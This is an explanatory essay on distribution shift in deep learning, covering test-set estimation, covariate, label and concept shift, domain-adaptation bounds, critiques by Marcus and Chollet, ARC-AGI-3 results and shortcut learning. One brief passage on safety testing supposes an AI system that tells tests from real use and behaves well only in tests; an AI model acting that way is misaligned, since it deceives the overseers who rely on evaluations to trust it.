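# Distribution shift as a critique of deep learning, and neural networks designed to perceive more like people

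## What a network learns from its data, and what a test score measures

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple arithmetic units and trained on large collections of examples. It has been the main approach to computer vision since about 2012. Researchers usually judge a vision network by its accuracy on test images from the same source as its training images, and many networks do very well. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is later used on. Accuracy often drops under such a shift, so some critics of deep learning argue that the field reads too much into its test scores. Some of these critics, and many vision scientists, want networks that perceive more like people, for instance by using feedback during recognition or by copying circuits from the visual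 system.

### From pixels to an answer

An image classifier takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers with three per pixel for red, green and blue, and returns a label. Each unit in the first layer multiplies some of these numbers by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Without this function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. The results feed the next layer, which has its own weights, and the process repeats, sometimes through a hundred layers or more. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. With only two classes, a score of 4.1 for "cat" and 2.3 for "dog" becomes 86% and 14%, so the classifier returns "cat". A network that computes its answer in one pass from input to output, as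 this one does, is called a feedforward network.

The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. For each training image, a loss function measures how bad the output is, given the correct label. The usual loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right class, so if the picture above shows a cat, the loss is about 0.15, and if it shows a dog, the loss is about 2. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the average loss on a batch of images, makes the changes, and goes on to the next batch.

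What this procedure pushes down is the average loss over the training set. CS 182's *Distribution shift* (2022), a set of university lecture slides, has the standard notation. Write θ for all the weights together, and ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss on an image x with label y. For N training examples the training loss, or empirical risk, is

R̂(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

The quantity that matters to a user is the expected loss, or risk,

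R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; X, Y)],

which is the average over every image and label that the source of the data could produce, each counted as often as the source produces it. That pattern of frequencies is the distribution, p(x, y). It can allow for ambiguity: in the set-up of *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) each input has a spread of possible labels instead of one fixed label, which makes room for noisy labelling. Anyone can compute the training loss from a list of files. Nobody can compute the expected loss, because nobody has the whole distribution of, say, photographs of cats.

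*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes an extreme case in which a program memorises the training set and looks up the label whenever it sees a familiar image. Its training accuracy is perfect, but it can only guess on new images. Real networks do far better on new images, although many of them have enough weights to memorise a large training set. Very many settings of the weights fit the same training data but give different outputs on other images. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well.

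### What a held-out test set estimates

Researchers test how a network does on images it has not seen by holding some back from training. The Stanford AI Lab describes the usual routine: collect a set of examples, split it at random, train on one part and test on the other. This relies on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same distribution. A random split ensures that both parts come from the same distribution, because every photograph has the same chance of ending up in the test set. It does not ensure that the collection resembles the images the network will be used on. According to the CS 182 slides, almost all supervised learning depends on the i.i.d. assumption, and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani has called it "the big lie of machine learning".

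Where the assumption holds, the test score is a very good measure of the classifier's true error rate, ε. The classifier is fixed before the test, and its choice did not depend on the test images, so each test image is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability ε. The share of wrong answers among n test images is therefore an unbiased estimate of ε, with a standard deviation of √(ε(1−ε)/n), which is never more than √(0.25/n). Dive into Deep Learning calculates that with 2,500 test images, one standard deviation is at most one percentage point. About 10,000 images give 95% confidence of being within one point of the true error rate, or about 15,000 by a stricter calculation that holds for finite samples. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many images. The training score has no such guarantee, because training chose the weights to get the training images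 right.

But ε is an error rate under one particular distribution. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of daytime photographs and 60% of night-time ones. If 90% of the photographs in the collection are daytime shots, its accuracy on the collection is about 94%, and a random test set will give roughly that figure. On a different set of photographs, half of them taken at night, its accuracy is 79%. On night-time photographs alone, it is 60%. The weights are the same in all three cases, and a larger test set from the original collection would only estimate the 94% more precisely. If the collection had contained no night-time photographs, the test score would have been compatible with any accuracy at night, from 0 to 100%.

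Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a worst case in which the photographs stay the same but the labels swap, so that every "cat" is now a "dog" and every "dog" is now a "cat". A classifier that was 95% accurate is now 5% accurate, and the drop can't be detected from the new photographs without their labels. Any guarantee about performance under shift therefore has to assume something about how the old and new distributions are related. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and data from a different one are called out-of-distribution. A held-out test set measures in-distribution accuracy.

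A test score also becomes less reliable as the test set is reused. If twenty teams try their classifiers on the same test set, one of them may get a high score by luck, and a team that redesigns its network after seeing its score is using information about the test set in the design. This problem is separate from distribution shift, and a fresh test set from the same source would fix it. Both problems matter more because researchers rely so heavily on test scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes predictive benchmarks, shared datasets on which models compete for the best score, as the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists among critics' complaints that researchers may end up building models that exploit quirks of the data, and that benchmark results carry over badly to the real world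 for many reasons.

### Kinds of shift

Researchers most often sort shifts by which part of p(x, y) changes. This distribution can be split into p(x) p(y | x), which is how often each image occurs times how likely each label is given that image, or into p(y) p(x | y), which is how often each class occurs times how likely each image is given that class.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Wong (2022), in *Distribution shift*, gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. In one place, people photograph dogs mostly outdoors and cats mostly indoors, and in another, they photograph cats outdoors more often. The mix of pictures differs between the two places, but the correct label for any given picture is the same.

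Label shift is a change in the class frequencies p(y) while p(x | y), the distribution of images within each class, stays the same. For example, a classifier might be trained on 1,000 photographs of each of 1,000 classes. People do not photograph all of these things equally often, so in use the classifier receives images of some classes constantly and others almost never.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the probability of a label given an input. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates it with the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States. A photograph of a glass of cola might be labeled "soda" in one state and "pop" in another, so a classifier trained on labels from the first state would mislabel the same photograph in the second.

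A different way of sorting starts from where the data come from. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, treat all the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d, and the training distribution is a weighted sum of them:

P_train = Σ q_train(d) · P_d.

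The test distribution has the same form but different weights, and two cases matter most. In the first, which Koh and colleagues call domain generalization, every domain in the test had zero weight in training. One of the datasets contains images of tissue slides from five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether an image contains tumour. The network is trained on slides from some of the hospitals and tested on slides from another.

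The other case is subpopulation shift, in which every group in the test also appears in the training data, but in different proportions. For example, a network that classifies land use from satellite photographs trains on images from all regions of the world, but not in equal numbers. Its overall accuracy can hide poor performance in one region. Koh and colleagues show a model with 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. They therefore usually score subpopulation shift by accuracy on the worst group, and new domains by average accuracy.

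These categories overlap, and writers sometimes classify the same case differently. A new domain often brings several changes at once. Beery (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization*, points out that the mix of animal species differs from one fixed wildlife camera to the next, so moving to a new camera changes the class frequencies as well as the scenery. The satellite dataset also combines two problems, since its training pictures date from before 2013 and its test pictures from after 2016. *Dive into Deep Learning* treats going from photographs of cats to cartoons of cats as covariate shift, because the cartoons still show cats. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, holds that the relation between image and class is so distorted in the cartoons that it is more practical to treat it as a new function to learn.

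The classification is still useful because the available repairs depend on it. Under covariate shift, an engineer can retrain with each training image weighted by the ratio p_new(x)/p_train(x), so that images typical of the new setting count for more. Estimating the ratio requires only unlabelled images from the new setting. However, every kind of new image must have had some chance of appearing in the training data. Where p_train(x) is zero, the weight is infinite, and if the training data contains only photographs, reweighting them cannot supply the missing cartoons. Under label shift, the engineer can estimate the new class frequencies from how often the classifier now predicts each class and how often it is known to mistake one class for another. This works if the classifier was reasonably accurate to begin with and no new classes have appeared. After a drastic concept shift, the engineer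 can do little except collect new labels and retrain.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most of the image classifiers in the research on distribution shift use one of two designs. One is the convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often three by three, that responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and it uses the same weights at every position. By the count in Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a layer that connects every pixel of a 1,000 by 1,000 grey image to every unit of an equally large grid needs a trillion weights. Using the same weights at every position cuts this to about four million, and restricting each unit to a three-by-three window cuts it to nine. Later layers combine the filter responses into larger patterns. The design has a built-in assumption, or inductive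 bias, that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern such as a whisker means the same thing wherever it appears in the image.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers then update every token with a weighted sum of information from all the tokens. The network computes the weights anew for each image, based on how well the content of one token matches that of another. Two patches at opposite corners can therefore influence each other in a single layer, whereas a convolutional network has to pass the information through many layers or use much larger filters. MIT's textbook chapter *Transformers* gives this limitation of convolutional networks as the motivation for the design. However, the transformer has a weaker built-in bias. Raschka notes in *Machine Learning Q and AI* that it lacks convolution's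 automatic handling of position and has to learn more of it from data.

### Human vision in outline

The fovea, the centre of the retina, provides fine detail across only about two degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Vision gets steadily coarser towards the periphery, and people make up for this by moving their eyes about three times a second. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the middle of the brain to the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical stage of vision, at the back of the head. Cells in V1 respond mainly to local edges, each cell responding best to a certain orientation in a certain small patch of the scene. (David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered such cells in cats in the late 1950s.) The signals then travel through further areas to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, where cells respond to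 whole objects or faces and tolerate changes in position and size. The first wave of activity takes about a tenth of a second to get there. At almost every stage, connections also carry feedback from later areas to earlier ones while recognition is still going on. A standard convolutional network or vision transformer has no such feedback. It takes in the whole image at one resolution, and once a layer has computed its output for that image, nothing later in the network can revise it.

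## The argument that success on one distribution does not carry over

Critics of deep learning complain that people treat a held-out test score as evidence of much more than accuracy on one distribution. For example, when a network correctly labels 95% of the images in a certain collection, people conclude that it can recognise objects in general, though nobody has tested that broader claim.

### Premises and conclusion

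Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on examples from one distribution.
2. A held-out test set comes from the same distribution, so the test score estimates accuracy on that distribution only.
3. In use, the network usually receives inputs from a somewhat different distribution.
4. Without some further fact about how the two distributions are related, high accuracy on the first is compatible with any accuracy on the second.
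5. Therefore, a high test score does not by itself justify the belief that the network will do well in use.

This conclusion is the weak version of the critique, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that success will carry over but does not predict failure. A hospital can meet that burden by testing a tumour classifier on its own slides before relying on it. Premise 3 is the easiest to dispute in a particular case. For example, a camera bolted above a conveyor belt may produce much the same pictures for years.

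The strong version of the argument is that networks trained this way cannot generalise beyond their data at all. This doesn't follow from the four premises, which don't settle how accurate a network will be on other distributions. A critic has to add the premise that such training always produces networks that only fill in the gaps between their training examples. That premise is empirical, and good results outside the training distribution would count against it.

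The weak version also applies to safety testing. Developers watch how an AI system behaves in a set of test situations and assume it will behave the same way in use, where the situations are different and mistakes have consequences. Behaviour that was very rare in the tests may become common in use, and a system that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the tests.

### Two patterns at once

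Achler and Amir made an early version of this critique in *Neuroscience and AI Share the Same Elegant Mathematical Trap* (2009), a two-page conference paper in which they also called for more brain-like recognition. They argue that both fields assume training and test data come from the same distribution. This assumption makes the mathematics elegant, because gradual changes to a network's connections can then fit any pattern and probability theory applies neatly, but natural scenes routinely violate it.

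Suppose a network trains on pattern A and pattern B separately, then receives an image with A and B side by side. No training image contained both patterns, so the new image is outside the training distribution, even though each pattern appeared in training. According to Achler and Amir, the network would need training on every possible pair, then every triple, and so on.

The number of possible mixtures grows quickly as more patterns are combined. *Evaluating the role of feedback regulation in recognition processing* (Achler, 2010) describes a test in which networks trained on 26 single patterns and then received mixtures of up to eight. There are 26!/(k!(26 − k)!) ways to choose k patterns out of 26, which gives 325 pairs, 2,600 triples and 1,562,275 groups of eight. Mixtures of two to eight patterns total about 2.5 million, without counting differences in where each pattern appears in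 the image.

Achler and Amir call this explosion of training cases the "superposition catastrophe" and trace it to a 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, an early neural network. The name also fits a more specific problem. A network might represent a letter by which of its stroke detectors are active. An F activates the detectors for an upright, a top bar and a middle bar, and an L activates those for an upright and a bottom bar. When both letters are present, the active detectors are exactly those for an E. The network has superposed the two sets, and the result doesn't show which detectors belonged to which letter.

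The count of possible inputs is correct, but a learner doesn't necessarily need an example of each one. A program that checked for each pattern separately could in principle handle all 2.5 million mixtures after training on 26 patterns. How close a network comes to this depends on its design. A convolutional network uses the same filters everywhere, so a B on the right of the image produces much the same local responses whether or not there is an A on the left. But a softmax output forces the class probabilities to add up to 100%, so the network can't give both A and B more than 50%. An engineer can fix that by giving each pattern its own yes-or-no output, though overlapping patterns are harder to handle.

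Achler and Amir also write that learning algorithms "require" the two distributions to be the same, which blurs the difference between the weak and strong versions. The usual guarantee does require this, but without it a trained network's answers may be good or bad.

Their argument from neuroscience is less persuasive. They point out that experiments disagree about which kinds of stimulation strengthen the connection between two neurons and which weaken it. This makes the brain's learning rule uncertain, but it gives little reason to doubt that brains learn by changing connections. They propose a network with inhibitory feedback from its outputs to its inputs, because they hold that such connections are about as common in the brain as forward ones.

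### How much error a shift can cause

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what one can prove about a classifier that trains on one domain, the source, and then moves to another, the target. They consider classifiers that choose between two labels and belong to some fixed class, such as all the networks that one design can produce with different weights. For every classifier h in the class,

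ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target. The best joint classifier, h*, is the member of the class with the smallest total error on the two domains. The last term, λ, is that total, so a large λ means that no classifier in the class is good at both.

The divergence, d(S, T), is based on how often two classifiers in the class give different answers on source images, compared with how often they do so on target images. It is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of classifiers, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

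The proof starts from the fact that the error of h on the target is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than their disagreement rate on the source. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their error rates there, because whenever they disagree, one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus λ, the sum of the error rates of h* on the source and target.

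Suppose a classifier has a 2% error rate on the source, the divergence is 0.6, and the best joint classifier has a total error of 3%. The target error is then at most 2% + 30% + 3% = 35%.

The bound allows a classifier with a 2% test error to be wrong on up to 35% of the new images. That figure is a ceiling, so it is a mistake to cite it as a prediction of failure. The actual error could be 10%, 2%, or lower than on the source. The divergence is taken from the pair of classifiers that shows the biggest gap, and the classifier in use may behave nothing like either of them.

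λ matters because labels can change while the photographs stay the same. If all the "cat" and "dog" labels swap, the divergence is zero, but every classifier's error rates before and after the swap add up to 100%. λ is therefore 100%, and the bound allows any error rate on the target. An engineer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images, roughly by training another classifier to tell source images from target images and measuring its accuracy, but estimating λ requires labels from the target.

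For modern networks, the bound is numerically almost useless. A network that can memorise a large training set can also memorise which images in a sample came from which domain. The class then contains one network that labels every image "cat" and another that labels the source images in the sample "cat" and the target images "dog". These two networks agree on every source image in the sample and disagree on every target image, so the estimated divergence is 2 and the bound is at least 100%.

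Estimating the divergence from a sample also adds a correction to the bound,

4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m),

where m is the number of unlabelled images from each domain and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The VC dimension, v, measures how flexible the class is: it is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With v = 1,000, which is tiny for a neural network, and a million images from each domain, the correction alone is about 68 percentage points.

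### What a guarantee has to assume

Even a better bound would depend on assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) study a learner that has labelled source data but only unlabelled target data. They consider three assumptions: the inputs in the two domains are similar, some classifier in the learner's class has low error on both, and the shift is a covariate shift, meaning the right label for any given input stays the same. They prove that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

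They also show that reweighting the training images, a standard correction for covariate shift, can hurt performance. Some pairs of tasks look identical in the data available for training, but reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

Estimating the loss of accuracy without labels also requires assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be calculated from the full source distribution and the full distribution of new inputs only if these also determine how likely each label is for each new input. They do under covariate shift, provided that every kind of new input also occurs in the source. No single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

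New inputs may also lie outside the range of the training inputs, a case that *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) covers. Functions that differ only there fit the training data equally well, so choosing between them requires an inductive bias, such as a rule that allows only straight lines. For some kinds of shift, even that rule isn't enough. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, treats the whole field as a search for assumptions weak enough to hold approximately in real problems and strong enough for an algorithm to benefit from them.

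Source data can be sufficient under the right assumption. A theorem in *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) concerns learners that first convert each input into a set of features. Suppose some set of features keeps the source error low, places every target input close to source inputs, and allows one labelling rule to work for both domains. A learner that can identify these features from source data alone will also do well on the target. But many sets of features may keep the source error low, and the other two properties depend on the target. Without prior knowledge that favours the right features, the learner may pick ones that fail badly on the target.

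These theorems support the weak version well, but they give little support to the idea that deep learning in particular is stuck, because they apply to every learner, including the human brain. If people cope better than networks with new conditions, they must have assumptions that suit the world, whether from evolution or from earlier experience. Making a network perceive more like a person is a way to give it those assumptions, and it will help only if the copied feature encodes them.

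### Marcus and Chollet

Two prominent critics made broader claims about deep learning in the late 2010s. One of them, the psychologist Gary Marcus, set out ten concerns in *Deep Learning* (2018). He distinguished interpolation (finding answers between known examples) from extrapolation (going beyond them). He argued that networks generalise well only when they have a lot of data and the test data is similar to the training data.

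Part of Marcus's evidence came from a program that had learned to play the video game Breakout but failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. In another experiment, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. People, by contrast, can learn a concept from one definition. A reader told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 immediately knows whether she has one. Marcus did not quite hold the strong version of the argument, though. He described several of the limits as holding "thus far", and granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique.

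François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, took a harder line in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), a post on the Keras Blog. He described a deep network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations that needs a dense sampling of examples to learn from. He called the result "local generalization", which breaks down when new inputs differ even slightly from the training data. He credited people with "extreme generalization", the ability to adapt to completely new situations with little or no new data. He wrote that a network would need thousands or even millions of practice launches to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few tries. He also held that deep learning could not do anything that requires reasoning, including programming, however much data it had.

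*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. The article also raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

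Chollet has built tests of how well AI systems handle novelty. His ARC Prize Foundation released the latest, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026), it consists of 135 game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with a good first-time human player. This ratio is squared, so a system that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% for that level.

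When ARC-AGI-3 was released, every leading model scored below 1%. Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026). Scores rose within months. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). With a different set-up, called a provider adapter, the same model scored 99.9%, the news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026.

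The set-up matters because people can build knowledge of a test into the software. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with hand-built software and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In July, Chollet held that general-purpose settings available to all of a company's customers are fair but software made for the benchmark is not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

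There is also some evidence that the gains are narrower than the scores suggest. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on these games, and it did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with the model having trained on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

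Even so, Chollet's 2017 version of the strong claim is no longer tenable. A defender could reply that these models train on so much data that the new tasks are not outside it, which may be true of some of them. But if every success is taken as proof that the task was inside the training distribution, the strong version no longer predicts anything. It needs a definition of "beyond the data" that someone can apply before seeing the result. The success of these models also doesn't show how an image classifier trained on one labelled collection will do on other images, because their training was far broader.

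### Whether brains also interpolate

Another reply to the critics is that networks do interpolate, but so do brains. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that both fit a huge number of adjustable connections to a huge number of examples, without discovering the rules that generated them. They call this "direct fit" and argue that it works because everyday experience covers the relevant situations so densely that most new cases fall between old ones.

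Researchers illustrated the idea with a small network that learned a sine wave from 10,000 points between −5 and 5. The network had about 180,600 weights, while the formula for the wave had a single free parameter. It predicted new points inside that range as well as the formula did, but its predictions were poor between 5 and 15 and between −15 and −5. In a second experiment, a recurrent network, which works through a sequence step by step, learned to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second. It succeeded at 3 and 4, which the researchers had left out of the training data, and failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

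This result seems to support Marcus. Hasson and colleagues then changed the curve so that it was a sine wave only between −5 and 5 and varied arbitrarily outside that range. After retraining on 30,000 points from the whole range, the same network fitted the whole curve, while the sine formula was wrong outside −5 to 5. They think that much of the real world is like the second curve, with no simple rule to find, and that it is better to sample such a world widely than to look for a formula.

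Hasson and colleagues use face recognition as their main example from perception. FaceNet, a neural network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, reached 95–99% accuracy on standard tests, which included people who were not in its training data. The researchers expect the same network to do worse on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones. People have a similar weakness, called the other-race effect. Each person also knows only about 5,000 faces, so on this view people are experts on the faces they usually meet rather than on faces in general.

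The experiments with curves show that a network can do well by interpolating and can fail outside the range of its data, but they don't show how brains work. The other-race effect fits the direct-fit account, but it would also fit a brain that interpolates over faces and uses rules for other things. Hasson and colleagues accept that current direct-fit models fall short on some high-level cognitive tasks, and learning "schmister" from one sentence may be one of them.

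Object recognition is a better case for direct fit, since people have years of visual experience before anyone compares them with a network. If it is right about vision, people's reliability comes largely from what they have seen, and a network with brain-like circuits but a narrow set of training images would still fail on unfamiliar ones.

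## Why networks come to rely on cues that stop working

A narrow set of training images leaves a network without experience of many situations. It can also teach the network to rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but stop doing so when the data change. The standard example is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a network can classify nearly all of them correctly from the background without learning anything about either animal.

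Suppose that in one collection of images, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the background scores 95% on a random test set from that collection. It scores 5% on a second collection, where 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, and 50% where background and animal are unrelated. Another classifier might use only the animal and be right 95% of the time on any background. It would match the first classifier's score on the first collection and still score 95% on the second.

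### How an easy cue crowds out a harder one

In a simple example, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels using 100 training images, of which 95 show the animal against its usual background and five are exceptions. The classifier adds two numbers, one from the background and one from the animal, after multiplying each by its own weight. The sign of each number indicates cow or camel. The background number is five times as large, which is a simple way to represent a cue that is easier to learn. Under the usual loss, each image changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the right class.

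At the start every p is 0.5, so each image pushes with a force of 0.5. All 100 images push the animal weight in the right direction, for a total of 50. On the background weight, 95 images push one way and five push the other, for a net force of 45, which becomes 225 because the background number is five times as large as the animal number. Each cue's contribution to the answer is its weight times its number, so the factor of five applies again, and the background's contribution grows more than twenty times as fast as the animal's.

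Soon the classifier relies almost entirely on the background. If it used nothing else, it would settle at 95% confidence in whatever the background indicated, because there the 95 ordinary images and the five exceptions push the background weight equally hard in opposite directions (95 × 0.05 = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75). The loss on the ordinary images is now small and has flattened out. All 100 images still push the animal weight in the right direction, but the total push has dropped from 50 to 9.5, and half of it comes from the five exceptions.

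If the classifier can get those five images right only by using the animal, the remaining training signal slowly increases the animal weight until the animal counts for more than the background. But a large network can memorise five images by some accidental detail, such as a twig in one corner. Their loss then also drops towards zero, leaving almost no signal for learning about animals.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated a classifier that could use two cues, the animal and the background. The background matched the animal in 90% of the training examples and half of the test examples. When the examples contained only these two cues, the classifier learned the background first, then switched to the animal and classified even the mismatched examples correctly. When each example also included its own random numbers, the classifier used them to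 memorise the mismatched training examples and kept classifying new examples by background. Its training accuracy was perfect in both cases.

A network can come to rely on a shortcut even when the shortcut adds no information about the label, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number gave the label perfectly. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large and matched the label 90% of the time. The remaining 298 were noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Its accuracy was about 90% on the test examples where the shortcut still held and about 30% on the others.

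Using the perfect cue alone would have given the same training accuracy and no test errors. But when a linear classifier can separate the training examples, this kind of training moves towards the smallest weights that get every example right by a fixed margin. A shortcut with large values needs only a small weight, and when there are many noise values, tiny weights on them are enough to correct the few exceptions. The classifier in this experiment had fewer weights than training examples, so the problem is not limited to oversized networks.

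*Gradient starvation* occurs when an easy cue deprives a harder one of the signal needed to learn it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, altered so that light intensity revealed the class. The altered photographs still contained whiskers and outlines, but a network trained on them learned light intensity instead, as its results on unaltered photographs showed.

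In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points on a plane using both their horizontal and vertical positions. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, leaving just enough room for a straight line between the classes, and the network began to ignore the vertical position. Longer training, a different optimisation method and the usual techniques against overfitting did not change this. The researchers also proved, for a simplified network with two linked cues, that strengthening the dominant cue reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They note that this can be useful when the dominant cue also holds in the test data, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker cues that are only accidents of the training set.

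*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small but fully nonlinear network can learn a shortcut before the real rule. In the problem it studies, the label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input is informative on its own. A third input usually agrees with the label. The network learns this shortcut exponentially fast, which then hinders it from learning the real rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% on examples where it doesn't, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule if there were no shortcut.

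The proof assumes that exceptions become vanishingly rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when exceptions stay a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the real rule, though it doesn't forget the shortcut. This fits the simulation by Bayat and colleagues. Training in the proof uses fresh examples at every step, so the network has nothing to memorise, and a steady supply of exceptions can lead it to learn the real rule.

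### Whether changing the training helps

If this account is right, it should be possible to reduce reliance on shortcuts by changing how the loss treats easy examples. Puli and colleagues tried loss functions that start to rise again once the network gets an example right by more than a set margin, which keeps the margins on ordinary images from growing much larger than those on the exceptions. This reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks. Bayat and colleagues looked for examples that the main network could get right only by memorising them, using predictions from networks that had not trained on those examples. They then made these examples count for more.

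One test of this training method used celebrity photographs, where the task is to tell whether someone is blond. Few men in the collection are blond, so networks tend to use a person's sex as a shortcut. Without labels for the shortcut, the method raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 54.3% under ordinary training to 89.9%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.3%.

Results like this depend a lot on the conditions of the test. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the background suits the bird in 95% of the training images, as in the toy case above. A repair called Just Train Twice trains a network, finds the images it gets wrong, and trains a second network with extra copies of those images. Bayat and colleagues list its accuracy on the worst group as 86.7%. But Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut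 Solutions*, got only 32.9%, against 32.2% for ordinary training. In the first case, someone had labelled the backgrounds in the images used to select the final model. Li and colleagues chose models by ordinary accuracy alone and trained every network from scratch. A repair that needs someone to know the shortcut beforehand is of limited use to an engineer who doesn't know what the network has learned. (Li and colleagues propose a different kind of classifier, which has to model the whole image.)

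### Wildlife cameras and hospitals

Shortcuts also turn up in data that nobody designed to contain them. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona used photographs from fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, each of which takes thousands of pictures of the same scene. They trained a network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images the same cameras took on other days and on images from new locations. It misclassified about 19% of the images from the familiar locations and about 41% from the new ones.

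The background is an obvious likely cause, so the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal. Errors fell to about 8% at familiar locations and about 20% at new ones. This suggests that the rest of the scene causes much of the error, but the error rate still more than doubles at new locations when most of the scene is removed. Lighting, camera angle and distance also differ from place to place.

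The hospital cases are more worrying, and in one of them the researchers could measure how much the shortcut helped the network. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues collected about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American sources. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. After training on images from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital, the network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

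About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Mount Sinai therefore supplied roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined data, but only about a fifth of the other images. Zech and colleagues calculated that a classifier using only an image's source would have an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the source with more than 99.9% accuracy. One clue was the small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right.

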